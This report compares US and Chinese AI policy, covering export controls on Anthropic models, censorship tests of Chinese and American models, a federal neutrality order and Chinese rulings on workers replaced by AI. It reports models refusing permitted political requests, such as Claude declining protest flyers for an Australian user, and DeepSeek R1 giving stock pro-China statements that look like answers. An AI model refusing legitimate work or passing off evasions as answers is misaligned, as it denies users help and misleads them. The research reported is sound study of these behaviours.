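### The American directive of 12 June

A few months later the government restricted Anthropic's products again, this time through export controls. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later it received an order to cut off every foreign national from both models, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Hogue-Spears explains in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

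The Commerce Department issued the order, citing national security authorities. American export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. That rule usually applies to technology the foreigner can take away, such as designs or source code. Someone using Fable receives answers, but not the model itself. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation and advised developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

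Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and officials may have had evidence that they did not share. The company still supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe models, provided that the process was transparent and based on technical facts.

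The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Hogue-Spears reports that approved American organisations got Mythos back first and that Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. The restrictions lasted 18 days, which could mean that Anthropic fixed a real weakness or that officials had overreacted.

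### China's draft of 16 October

China has been moving towards export limits of its own. In July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to Hogue-Spears. On 16 October the ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters.

The draft has wide exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it covers a company that deploys a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list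 takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

| | US directive | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Two models from one company | 23 technologies, whichever company exports them |
| Foreigners who use a model online | Barred | Not covered |
| Open-source technology | Not affected | Exempt if already public; simpler licensing for exports |
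| Notice | Immediate order | Published as a draft |
| Outcome | Lifted after 18 days | Not yet final |

Under the draft, a foreign bank could keep renting a restricted Chinese model online, but its Chinese supplier would need permission to install the model in the bank's own data centre. This would let Chinese companies continue earning money abroad without handing over their best technology.

The ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. That can't be the whole explanation, because foreign criminals could still use the model online, although the provider could at least monitor them. The exemptions fit better with an aim of keeping know-how in China. The American directive, by contrast, stopped people from using the models at all, even though they could not have copied them.

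### Meta's purchase of Manus

Chinese founders started Manus, which makes AI agents, and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta then bought the company for about $2 billion. In April 2026, China's NDRC ordered Meta to unwind the completed deal after a national security review, according to Hogue-Spears.

The order cancelled a sale that both the buyer and the owners wanted. It also showed other Chinese founders that moving a company abroad might not put it outside the Chinese government's control. The government may hope to keep talented engineers working for China, but cancelling a sale cannot make them return from Singapore. If founders respond by leaving earlier or starting their companies elsewhere, China could lose some of the talent the order was meant to protect.

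### Why spending totals mislead

No pair of figures compares all public spending on AI in China and the United States. The closest comparison is government support for chips, since both governments have announced large sums for it.

| Programme | Amount | Whose money | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's third chip fund | 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) | Mostly state | Capital to invest over several years |
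| US chip factory incentives | $39 billion | Federal | Money that Congress set aside in 2022 |
| China's national AI fund | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | Mostly state | Capital to invest |
| US defence agreements with four AI companies | Up to $800 million | Federal | The most the department may spend |
| Stargate data centres | $500 billion | Private | A plan announced for four years |

The two chip programmes are similar in size, but the Chinese fund buys shares, while the American one was designed mainly to give grants. Private investment differs far more. Stanford University's AI Index counted $109.1 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024, nearly twelve times the $9.3 billion in China. That count leaves out much of what large companies spend from their own profits. Bank of America analysts estimated in mid-2025 that China's capital spending on AI would reach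 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with up to 400 billion, more than half of the total, coming from the government.

Politicians add to the confusion by announcing private plans as if they were national ones. Trump presented Stargate at the White House in January 2025, but the $500 billion was to come from companies such as OpenAI and SoftBank, so comparing it with a Chinese state fund is little help in judging which government spends more. In China, public and private money mix within the same funds. The "nearly 1 trillion yuan" for venture capital includes private money that the government hoped to attract.

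The same money can also be counted twice. The U.S. government paid for its Intel shares with money already promised under the CHIPS Act, so the $8.9 billion shouldn't be added to that law's total. Similarly, China's third chip fund is an investor in the national AI fund, so adding the two funds together would count some money twice.

### National power and public benefit

Both governments may be putting national power first and mentioning the public to make their plans sound better. The American plan describes a race, and the Chinese plan measures the adoption of AI more carefully than the sharing of its benefits. Another interpretation is that the public needs growth and security as much as governments do. A stronger economy can pay for hospitals, and an AI model that helps criminals break into computer networks threatens ordinary people as well as armies.

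Spending on chips and data centres doesn't show whether a government puts national power or public benefit first, because it would want them in either case. Cases where the two aims conflict are better evidence. The Pentagon's insistence on unrestricted use suggests that national power comes first, since the limits it rejected included one on surveillance of Americans. The Manus order also supports this, because Beijing treated keeping the company as more important than its owners' freedom to sell.

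Rivalry between the two countries explains other decisions less well. Washington restored foreigners' access to Fable within weeks, and China's draft leaves online access open. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. Revenue and Nvidia's wishes must also have mattered, because a government that cared only about its lead over China would hardly have allowed the sale of better chips to its rival.

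Later evidence could better distinguish between the two readings. China could publish what each of its 136 projects achieves, such as whether a medical project shortens waiting times. If the government ran short of money and cut the medical projects before the strategic ones, the first reading would look stronger. In the United States, it would help to know whether officials would accept an independent check on their restrictions, or a law against the kind of surveillance that Anthropic refused to support. How a government uses profits from its shareholdings also matters, since it could spend them on public services or reinvest them in the same industry.

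At present the first reading explains military purchasing and the Manus order better, while civilian spending is compatible with both.

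## Tests of whether models repeat official positions

Researchers can look for political control in AI products by asking Chinese and foreign models the same political questions, often in both Chinese and English. A model may refuse to answer, leave out an important fact or state something false. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) calls refusals "hard censorship" and omissions "soft censorship", so a test that counts only refusals will miss soft censorship.

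### Chinese and American models on the same questions

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. For most models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations, giving 14,500 answers per model in each language.

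When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. Pan and Xu also counted answers that failed to convey the key facts. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek failed to convey the key facts about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's rate is a rough guide to how often models make ordinary mistakes, so only the difference between DeepSeek's rate and OpenAI's suggests censorship.

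Pan and Xu checked whether the Chinese models were just weaker or more cautious in general. They looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that Baidu's censored search engine does cover. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, which a general weakness would not explain.

Pan and Xu both work at American universities and own shares in American technology companies, which they say did not influence the study. The test's age is a bigger problem, because they wrote the questions in June 2023 and seven of the nine models date from that year.

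CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had a more obvious interest in the result. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, as Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates". The gap looks smaller in the underlying rates, which TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2% to 3% for American models.

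CAISI then tested a model from Moonshot AI with a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These findings are credible because they are broadly consistent with academic tests. But the government decides which results to publish, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost.

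### The same petition in Beijing and Washington

Chinese and American models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of politics. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead changed only the place in each request. They wrote 216 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. A third were set in Chinese cities, a third in cities in a foreign democracy, and a third in invented towns.

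They gave these requests in English to four Chinese models (Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, Doubao and DeepSeek) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each percentage below therefore covers 288 answers.

| Setting of the request | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

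Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it opposed the government. The models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but 42% of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism.

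When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the Chinese models refused less bluntly. They gave evasive responses, such as heavily qualified answers, to 23% of the political requests, compared with 2% in English. The gap between requests about China and requests about other places was also smaller in Chinese, though it widened when the researchers counted evasive responses as failures to help.

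The finding is specific to place. In a separate comparison of harmful requests, Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that Chinese models were especially strict about political ones.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write social media posts. The researchers work for pattrn.ai, which monitors state propaganda and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Most of the Chinese models were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to write a post based on a well-founded criticism of China than one based on a comparable harmless claim. The exception was GLM 5.2 from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Chinese companies evidently have some choice about how much to restrict a model, at least in the versions available abroad.

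### Filters, training and censored data

Three causes could produce these results. A company may add a filter to its service that blocks certain questions or answers. It may train the model to avoid some subjects so that the service can pass the CAC's tests. Or the model may learn official positions from training data that censors had already shaped, without anyone at the company intending it.

Filters are the easiest to identify. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts that Quelle and colleagues sent to Kimi K3, so the model never answered them. With an open-weight model, researchers can avoid such a filter by running the model on their own computers.

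Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 in *R1dacted*. They work at two American universities and at GFW Report, a group that studies Chinese internet censorship. They collected about 10,030 questions that R1 censored, after removing any that at least one of three American models had flagged as harmful. R1 answered 97% of these questions with a stock statement favourable to China and refused to answer 3%. Because the researchers kept only questions that triggered censorship, their total doesn't show how often R1 censors. The censorship was in the downloaded model as well as in DeepSeek's online service.

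The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reached a similar result with DeepSeek models on American-run cloud services, with the companies' optional filters switched off. R1 still refused 30% of requests to criticise the authorities in five countries with strict speech laws, including China, compared with 4% of such requests about five freer countries. Liu and colleagues, however, counted blocks by a company's platform as refusals, so filters may account for part of their 86%.

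Deliberate training and censored data both affect a model's parameters, so running the downloaded model can't show which one caused an answer. Comparing languages helps, since a model that learned official positions from Chinese text should repeat them more often in Chinese. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, so censored Chinese text is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

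Other evidence also suggests deliberate training. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step when it gave censored answers, a habit it is unlikely to have learned from newspapers. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. But this is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified internal features linked to Chinese government positions in both R1 and Qwen3, but this doesn't explain how the models acquired them.

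Training on censored text can by itself change how software classifies political statements. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared simple language software trained on Baidu's online encyclopedia with software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia. One headline said that Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The Baidu-trained software classed the headline as negative, while the Wikipedia-trained software classed it as positive.

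Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, tested the same idea on a modern model. They found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in a public training dataset, or 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents, matched media that the state had scripted or curated. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on just 6,400 such documents. In Chinese, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. This is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison between companies, because the researchers changed the training data themselves.

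### American models and official positions

American developers also train on Chinese text. Waight and colleagues asked American models about China's leaders and institutions in both languages, and human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75% of comparisons. The figure would be about 50% if the language made no difference. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the tests on newer models and found the same pattern in every one. He ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both languages. He agreed to join Google DeepMind after the journal had accepted the original paper, and some of his co-authors also have financial ties to technology companies.

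In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) points out that none of this shows that Beijing manipulated American companies. A model can repeat a government's position even when that government has no power over the developer.

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, tested ten models, including one of Meta's, in March 2026. The Board has an interest in persuading AI companies to adopt the human rights policies it recommends. Its researchers, working from Australia, asked the models in English for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

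| Model | Refused for freer countries | Refused for restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude refused more of these requests than either DeepSeek model. It declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Some models mentioned danger to protesters or foreign laws against insulting a ruler, though a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused. Whatever the reason, a user in Australia got less help, even though those foreign restrictions did not apply there.

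The flyers against Trump suggest that Claude was not protecting the American president. The Board also asked models for opinions and found that they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of freer countries. Llama described supporting the US government as a "civic duty", but it also recommended supporting the authorities in Britain, Chile and Taiwan. This looks more like a preference for democracies than a preference for the US government.

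Omissions are harder to rule out. Noels and colleagues asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found some censorship in all three groups, mostly tailored to each company's home audience. In a Western model, this could reflect the company's fear of controversy as easily as government pressure.

This report has less independent evidence on whether American models favour a party. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic gave Claude a score of 94% for political even-handedness, but Anthropic designed the test and sells the model. Even a model that treated Republicans and Democrats equally could be biased towards positions that both parties share.

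### The federal order on neutrality

In July 2025 Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report biased answers. An agency can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The rules do not bind national security systems or cover free open-source models, and they expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends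 them. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions under the same title.

Suppliers mainly have to provide documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of how they trained and tested the model. Agencies may also ask for bias test results and details of any changes the supplier made to satisfy a foreign government. The memo sets no pass mark like those in China's standard, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memo bans no particular model. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that suppliers can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

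The order is less neutral than its two principles. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the order was mainly aimed at diversity, equity and inclusion. As with the FTC's draft policy on objectivity, officials could choose whose biases to pursue. But the order governs purchases, so a company that loses a federal contract can still sell the same model to everyone else, unlike a Chinese company whose filing the CAC rejects.

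### The cost to users

Filtered answers on politics are a drawback for users even if the model is free and excellent at other work. Pan and Xu argue that people who know little about a subject lose the most, because they are asking in order to learn. They can at least tell from a refusal that something is missing, whereas R1's stock statements look like answers.

The filtering can also affect questions that seem unrelated to politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

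The researchers chose sensitive questions on purpose, so these tests don't measure how often users encounter filtered answers. If one in 500 of a person's questions were as sensitive as Pan and Xu's, DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate would affect about seven answers in 10,000. A programmer might never notice, while a journalist or someone organising a petition in China could run into refusals every day. Consumer apps may filter more than the developer connections that most researchers use. In Pan and Xu's manual tests, some prompts made Ernie Bot erase the whole conversation.

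## Court rulings and policies on workers replaced by AI

Chinese courts have ordered several employers to compensate workers they dismissed and replaced with AI, applying a labour law that took effect in 2008. An American employer could usually dismiss the same workers and owe them only the pay they had already earned.

### Zhou's dismissal in Hangzhou

In November 2022 a man the court identified only as Zhou became a quality assurance supervisor at a technology company in Hangzhou, earning 25,000 yuan (about $3,600) a month. According to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, he matched users' queries with language models and filtered out content that was illegal or violated privacy. Zhejiang Daily reported that his corrections helped improve the model that later took over his work.

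The company then offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan a month, a 40% pay cut, saying the model could now do the checking itself. Zhou was 35, with a mortgage, a young son and parents to support. He refused, and the company dismissed him in January 2025.

Chinese workers must take labour disputes to arbitration before going to court. The arbitration panel ruled the dismissal unlawful. The company sued in a district court in August 2025, lost, appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court and lost again. That court published the case on 28 April 2026, three days before International Workers' Day, in a set of typical cases about AI companies and their workers.

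The company had relied on article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer dismiss a worker if a "major change in the objective circumstances" behind the contract has made it impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The court found that the company was not closing a business or in financial trouble, but had chosen AI because it was cheaper. The company also had not shown that it could no longer perform the contract. The court considered the new job it offered unreasonable because the pay cut was so large, so the company had not properly tried to agree on new terms.

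Sina's *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026) gives the award as 261,695 yuan. eHangzhou reports that the company offered Zhou 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him, which would mean he fought for more than a year to get less. The figures differ by exactly 50,000 yuan, so one may be the full amount and the other what remained after an earlier payment, but this is a guess because neither account explains the difference.

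### Why adopting AI was not a "major change"

The labour ministry's old examples of a major change include a company's relocation, its merger into another company and the transfer of its assets. CBL Translations, a legal services firm, lists four conditions that an employer has to meet:

- The change came after the contract and neither side could have foreseen it.
- It came from outside and was beyond the company's control.
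- It made all or most of the contract impossible to perform.
- The employer first tried to negotiate new terms, including a comparable job.

Replacing a worker with AI usually fails several of these tests. The company decides whether to buy the software, when to start using it and whose job to cut. Some of the old work often continues in another form, so the employer could move or retrain the worker.

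The Beijing case of Liu, who had collected map data by hand since July 2009, depended on the same clause. In early 2024 his employer switched to automated collection with AI and abolished his department, and at the end of that year it dismissed him. Liu won in arbitration and then in two courts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Beijing's labour bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 as one of its ten typical disputes of the year. Beijing Daily reported that the arbitrators reasoned that the company had adopted AI voluntarily to stay competitive, and had shifted an ordinary business risk onto Liu by dismissing him.

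This reasoning is weak on foreseeability, because hardly anyone who signed a contract in 2009 expected AI to collect map data fifteen years later. The arbitrators answered that technical progress is a risk any business should expect, even if it cannot predict the particular technology. This is a sensible way to decide who bears the cost, but it stretches the word "foreseeable" quite far. The point about control is stronger, though it would also weaken if every competitor had switched to AI and a company that kept paying people would go bankrupt.

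A Guangzhou court did not rule out such a case when it found for Wei, a graphic designer who lost his job after three years because his employer said AI could do the work. Wei won because the company still employed designers on larger projects and could not prove that it had offered him such a job, which he said he would have taken. Chen Shiyuan, the appeal judge, told Workers' Daily that courts could not treat every AI replacement the same way. They had to consider whether the technology's effect on the particular industry and job had become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control.

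Wei's case also shows that the outcome can be uncertain. The arbitration panel ruled for the company, as China Youth Daily reported, and Wei got his money only because he then went to court.

### What an unlawful dismissal costs

Ordinary severance in China is one month's pay for each year of service. A final partial year of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one adds half a month's pay. The monthly figure is the worker's average pay over the previous twelve months. If this is more than three times the local average wage, the employer pays three times the local average instead, for at most twelve years of service. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes twice the ordinary amount.

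Take a worker with Zhou's salary and his dates at the Hangzhou company, and suppose that the local average wage is 8,000 yuan a month:

- Length of service: November 2022 to January 2025, or two years and less than six months, which counts as 2.5 months' pay
- Wage cap: 3 × 8,000 = 24,000 yuan, slightly below his salary of 25,000
- Ordinary severance: 2.5 × 24,000 = 60,000 yuan
- Compensation for unlawful dismissal: 2 × 60,000 = 120,000 yuan

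Without the cap, the two amounts would be 62,500 and 125,000 yuan. The cap matters more for people with very high salaries or long service. Liu was unlawfully dismissed after about fifteen and a half years, so he would receive about 31 months' pay if he earned less than the cap, but only 24 months' pay at the capped rate if he earned more.

Zhou received more than twice what this calculation gives, although Deutsche Welle reports that the court used the same formula of double severance. The most likely explanation is that the court also counted his earlier service. Zhejiang Daily reports that he had moved to the company, a new subsidiary, from a financial firm. Chinese rules count the earlier years if the employer arranged the move and did not pay severance at the time.

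In Wei's case, the company had already paid about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 yuan in place of notice. The courts ordered it to pay about 35,000 yuan more. This is not a large penalty for a company that expects to save a designer's salary every year.

In practice, the rulings do more to raise the cost of replacing a worker than to prevent it. Even Zhou's award equals only about ten and a half months of his old salary. If the AI did all his work at little cost, the company would recover the money within a year. A worker can ask for the job back instead of compensation, but a court will not order this if the contract can no longer continue.

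### China has not banned AI layoffs

The Chinese courts rejected one legal ground for dismissing workers replaced by AI, on the facts before them, and the law provides several others. News reports have often made the rulings sound broader. Caixin Global's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) is accurate, but a reader who misses the word "simply" could easily conclude that a Chinese company cannot cut jobs because of AI.

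| Route | What the employer needs | What the worker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual agreement | The worker's consent | A negotiated sum; at least ordinary severance if the employer proposed the exit |
| Collective redundancy | At least 20 job cuts, or 10% of the workforce; a listed reason, such as major technological innovation; consultation and a report to the labour bureau | Ordinary severance |
| Expiry of a fixed-term contract | A worker with no right to a permanent contract | Ordinary severance, unless the worker turned down renewal on equal or better terms |
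| Inability to do the job | Proof that the worker still could not do it after training or a transfer | Ordinary severance and 30 days' notice or a month's pay |
| Major change in objective circumstances | An outside change that makes the contract impossible to perform, and failed negotiations | Ordinary severance and 30 days' notice or a month's pay |

The collective redundancy rules fit AI replacement most closely, because article 41 mentions "major technological innovation". Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, told Workers' Daily that AI replacement belongs under these rules, not under the clause about objective circumstances. The employer must first try to change the affected workers' contracts. It must then consult the union or the whole staff for 30 days, and give priority for the remaining jobs to some workers, such as those who are their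 family's only earner.

A company can use article 41 if it replaces twenty people with AI, but not if it replaces one, unless the company is very small. The law may therefore protect Zhou better than it would protect a whole department. Few companies seem to have used this route so far. Yu Yue, a Beijing lawyer, blames unclear standards, strict procedures and high costs.

Employers can also avoid dismissals by hiring fewer people, and they have more reason to do so if dismissals become expensive. None of the rulings helps a graduate who never gets a first contract because a company gave the junior work to AI. An executive at Zhaopin, a recruitment site, told Zhejiang Daily that companies might eventually keep only about 40% of their posts, the core and technical ones, for full-time staff and use flexible labour for most of the rest.

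### How much the rulings will influence other cases

Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier rulings as American courts must follow a higher court's precedent. The Supreme People's Court publishes "guiding cases" that judges are supposed to consider, but the cases from Hangzhou and Beijing are only "typical cases" from a city court and a city labour bureau. They still matter because judges in the same city learn from them what their superiors think, and company lawyers read them too.

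The result could differ elsewhere. CBL Translations describes Beijing as strict on what counts as a major change, Shanghai as more lenient and Guangdong as in between. It mentions a possible exception for a company that must automate to survive, for instance because a new regulation requires it, but says such cases are extremely rare.

In July 2026, Zhejiang Daily's reporters found only 12 AI-replacement disputes in the national judgments database. The workers included data analysts, graphic designers and financial risk staff. One case dated back to 2017, when a Shanghai data analyst with 13 years' service lost his job to a system that his employer said did eight hours of work in ten minutes. The true number of disputes must be higher, because the database is incomplete and excludes those that end in settlement or arbitration.

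According to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, Hangzhou's courts handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, about 62% more than the year before. A court white paper says disputes involving AI and other new technology rose noticeably, but most of the total increase could have other causes, such as a weak economy.

### What lawyers and workers say

Jiang Xiaotong, who represented Zhou, told Sixth Tone that courts would now check whether circumstances had changed in the legal sense, whether the employer had negotiated fairly, and whether it had offered training or another job. Lawyers who advise companies reach a similar conclusion. CBL Translations recommends a written offer stating the new job's title, duties, pay and location, along with signed records of the negotiations. Such paperwork would help a worker whose employer sincerely wants to keep them, but a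 careful employer could also complete it without intending to keep anyone.

The workers sound less reassured. After more than a year of litigation, Zhou told China Youth Daily in May that he still could not understand why the company had ended his contract. A 32-year-old data developer at a Shanghai securities firm told Zhejiang Daily that his department would dismiss half its staff this year because AI had largely learned the business. A dental technician told Workers' Daily that two people could now do the work of five, and that her bonus had shrunk. She had kept her job, so the dismissal rules did not help her, and she was learning to use the digital equipment.

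Job anxiety affects even young people who have not yet started their careers. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes Elowen Wu, an economics graduate who had used chatbots throughout her studies but felt almost unskilled when she began an internship at an AI startup.

Some employers have used AI to imitate individual workers as well as to replace their tasks. A performer in Hangzhou left her company and later found that a game character in its new software sounded almost exactly like her. A court found that the company had violated her personality rights by training AI on recordings of her voice without permission. Workers may find it harder to prove a violation when a company copies their knowledge and habits from old documents and chat messages, because the employer probably owns much of that material.

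### The guidelines of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council issued guidelines on AI and employment (document No. 29 of 2026), and it published them a week later. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) groups their 18 tasks under six aims, from creating jobs to monitoring risks. Because the guidelines are an opinion, they direct officials, not companies. Their wording is firm for some tasks and very soft for others.

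| Measure | Status | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Assess job risks when reviewing AI projects in "market access" fields that could hit employment hard | Required of officials | Not stated |
| Assess job risks of other AI projects | Depends on "actual conditions" | Not stated |
| Control the scope and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries | Officials should be cautious; no limit or test | Not stated |
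| Give workers an "unemployment buffer period" | Encouraged | Not stated; presumably the employer |
| Pay unemployment benefits promptly and in full | Required under existing rules | The unemployment insurance fund, from employers' and workers' contributions |
| Offer displaced workers career advice, training and help finding jobs | Required for those who qualify under existing rules | No new budget given |
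| Bring flexible workers into the employees' pension scheme | Encouraged | Mostly the workers themselves |
| Extend occupational injury cover for platform workers | Announced, as a larger pilot | Platform companies, under the existing pilot |
| Improve pay for AI specialists and skilled workers | Companies should receive "guidance" | Employers |
| Survey AI's effects on jobs and prepare for mass unemployment | Announced | Not stated |

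The buffer period has attracted the most attention. According to Economic Daily, the term had never appeared in a national policy document before. A company that introduces AI on a large scale would tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. But the document does not specify how long the period should last or whether workers would stay on full pay. It only encourages companies to explore the idea, so Zhou's employer would not have had to offer him a buffer period.

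Job-risk assessments have more force because officials must carry them out for some projects. But the guidelines do not define a large impact on employment or require officials to reject a project that would cause one. They tell departments to coordinate support for workers who have to move. An official who wants to meet the AI Plus plan's adoption targets could therefore assess the damage, arrange some training courses and approve the project.

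The instruction on labour-intensive industries is similar. Officials should introduce AI first where labour is short or the work is dangerous, and carefully where many people could lose their jobs. These priorities are sensible, and local governments in China have enough influence over companies to carry out some of this, but nobody could check afterwards whether a city had been careful enough.

The part on income distribution is narrower than its title suggests and mainly concerns pay for people who work in AI or have scarce skills. It also encourages companies to invest in open-source projects and public-interest AI, so that more workers can benefit from the technology. It does not mention a levy on companies that automate or an income for those they replace. Under the preceding item, officials should use the "dividends" of AI to protect jobs and livelihoods, but that item also specifies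 no source of money.

A digest published with Zhang and Fan's *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (2026) also notes that funding for buffer periods, retraining and income support remains unspecified. Ministries or provinces could still specify it, as they often do after the State Council issues an opinion. In Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Wei Qijia, a researcher at a centre under the NDRC, goes further and suggests regulating job displacement that brings society no corresponding benefit. The guidelines contain no such rule, and it would be hard to write one because almost any employer could say that lower costs benefit its customers.

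### Delivery workers and their algorithms

Software partly manages millions of Chinese delivery workers by assigning orders, setting deadlines and determining penalties for late deliveries. Article 20 of the CAC's 2022 measures on recommendation algorithms requires platforms to protect these workers' pay, rest and holidays, and to improve the algorithms that set orders, pay, working hours, rewards and penalties. It sets no maximum working day and no minimum time for a delivery, so platforms with very different algorithms can all claim to comply.

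Under later guidance from the labour ministry, platforms that manage people by algorithm should publish the rules that directly affect those people's interests. Workers' Daily describes the guidance as an attempt to make platforms' rules fairer and more transparent and to give workers a say in them. However, publishing a rule does not give a rider much power to change it. Cheng Huibing, a Beijing judge, told the newspaper that employees' consent to management by algorithm may not mean much, because the employer knows more and is in a stronger position.

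There is some evidence that pressure from regulators has worked. In November 2024 the CAC and other departments began a campaign whose targets included delivery algorithms. Meituan, the largest food delivery platform, then promised to end fines for late deliveries by the end of 2025 and said it would make riders log off after 12 hours. Both changes go beyond what is required under article 20, which is vague.

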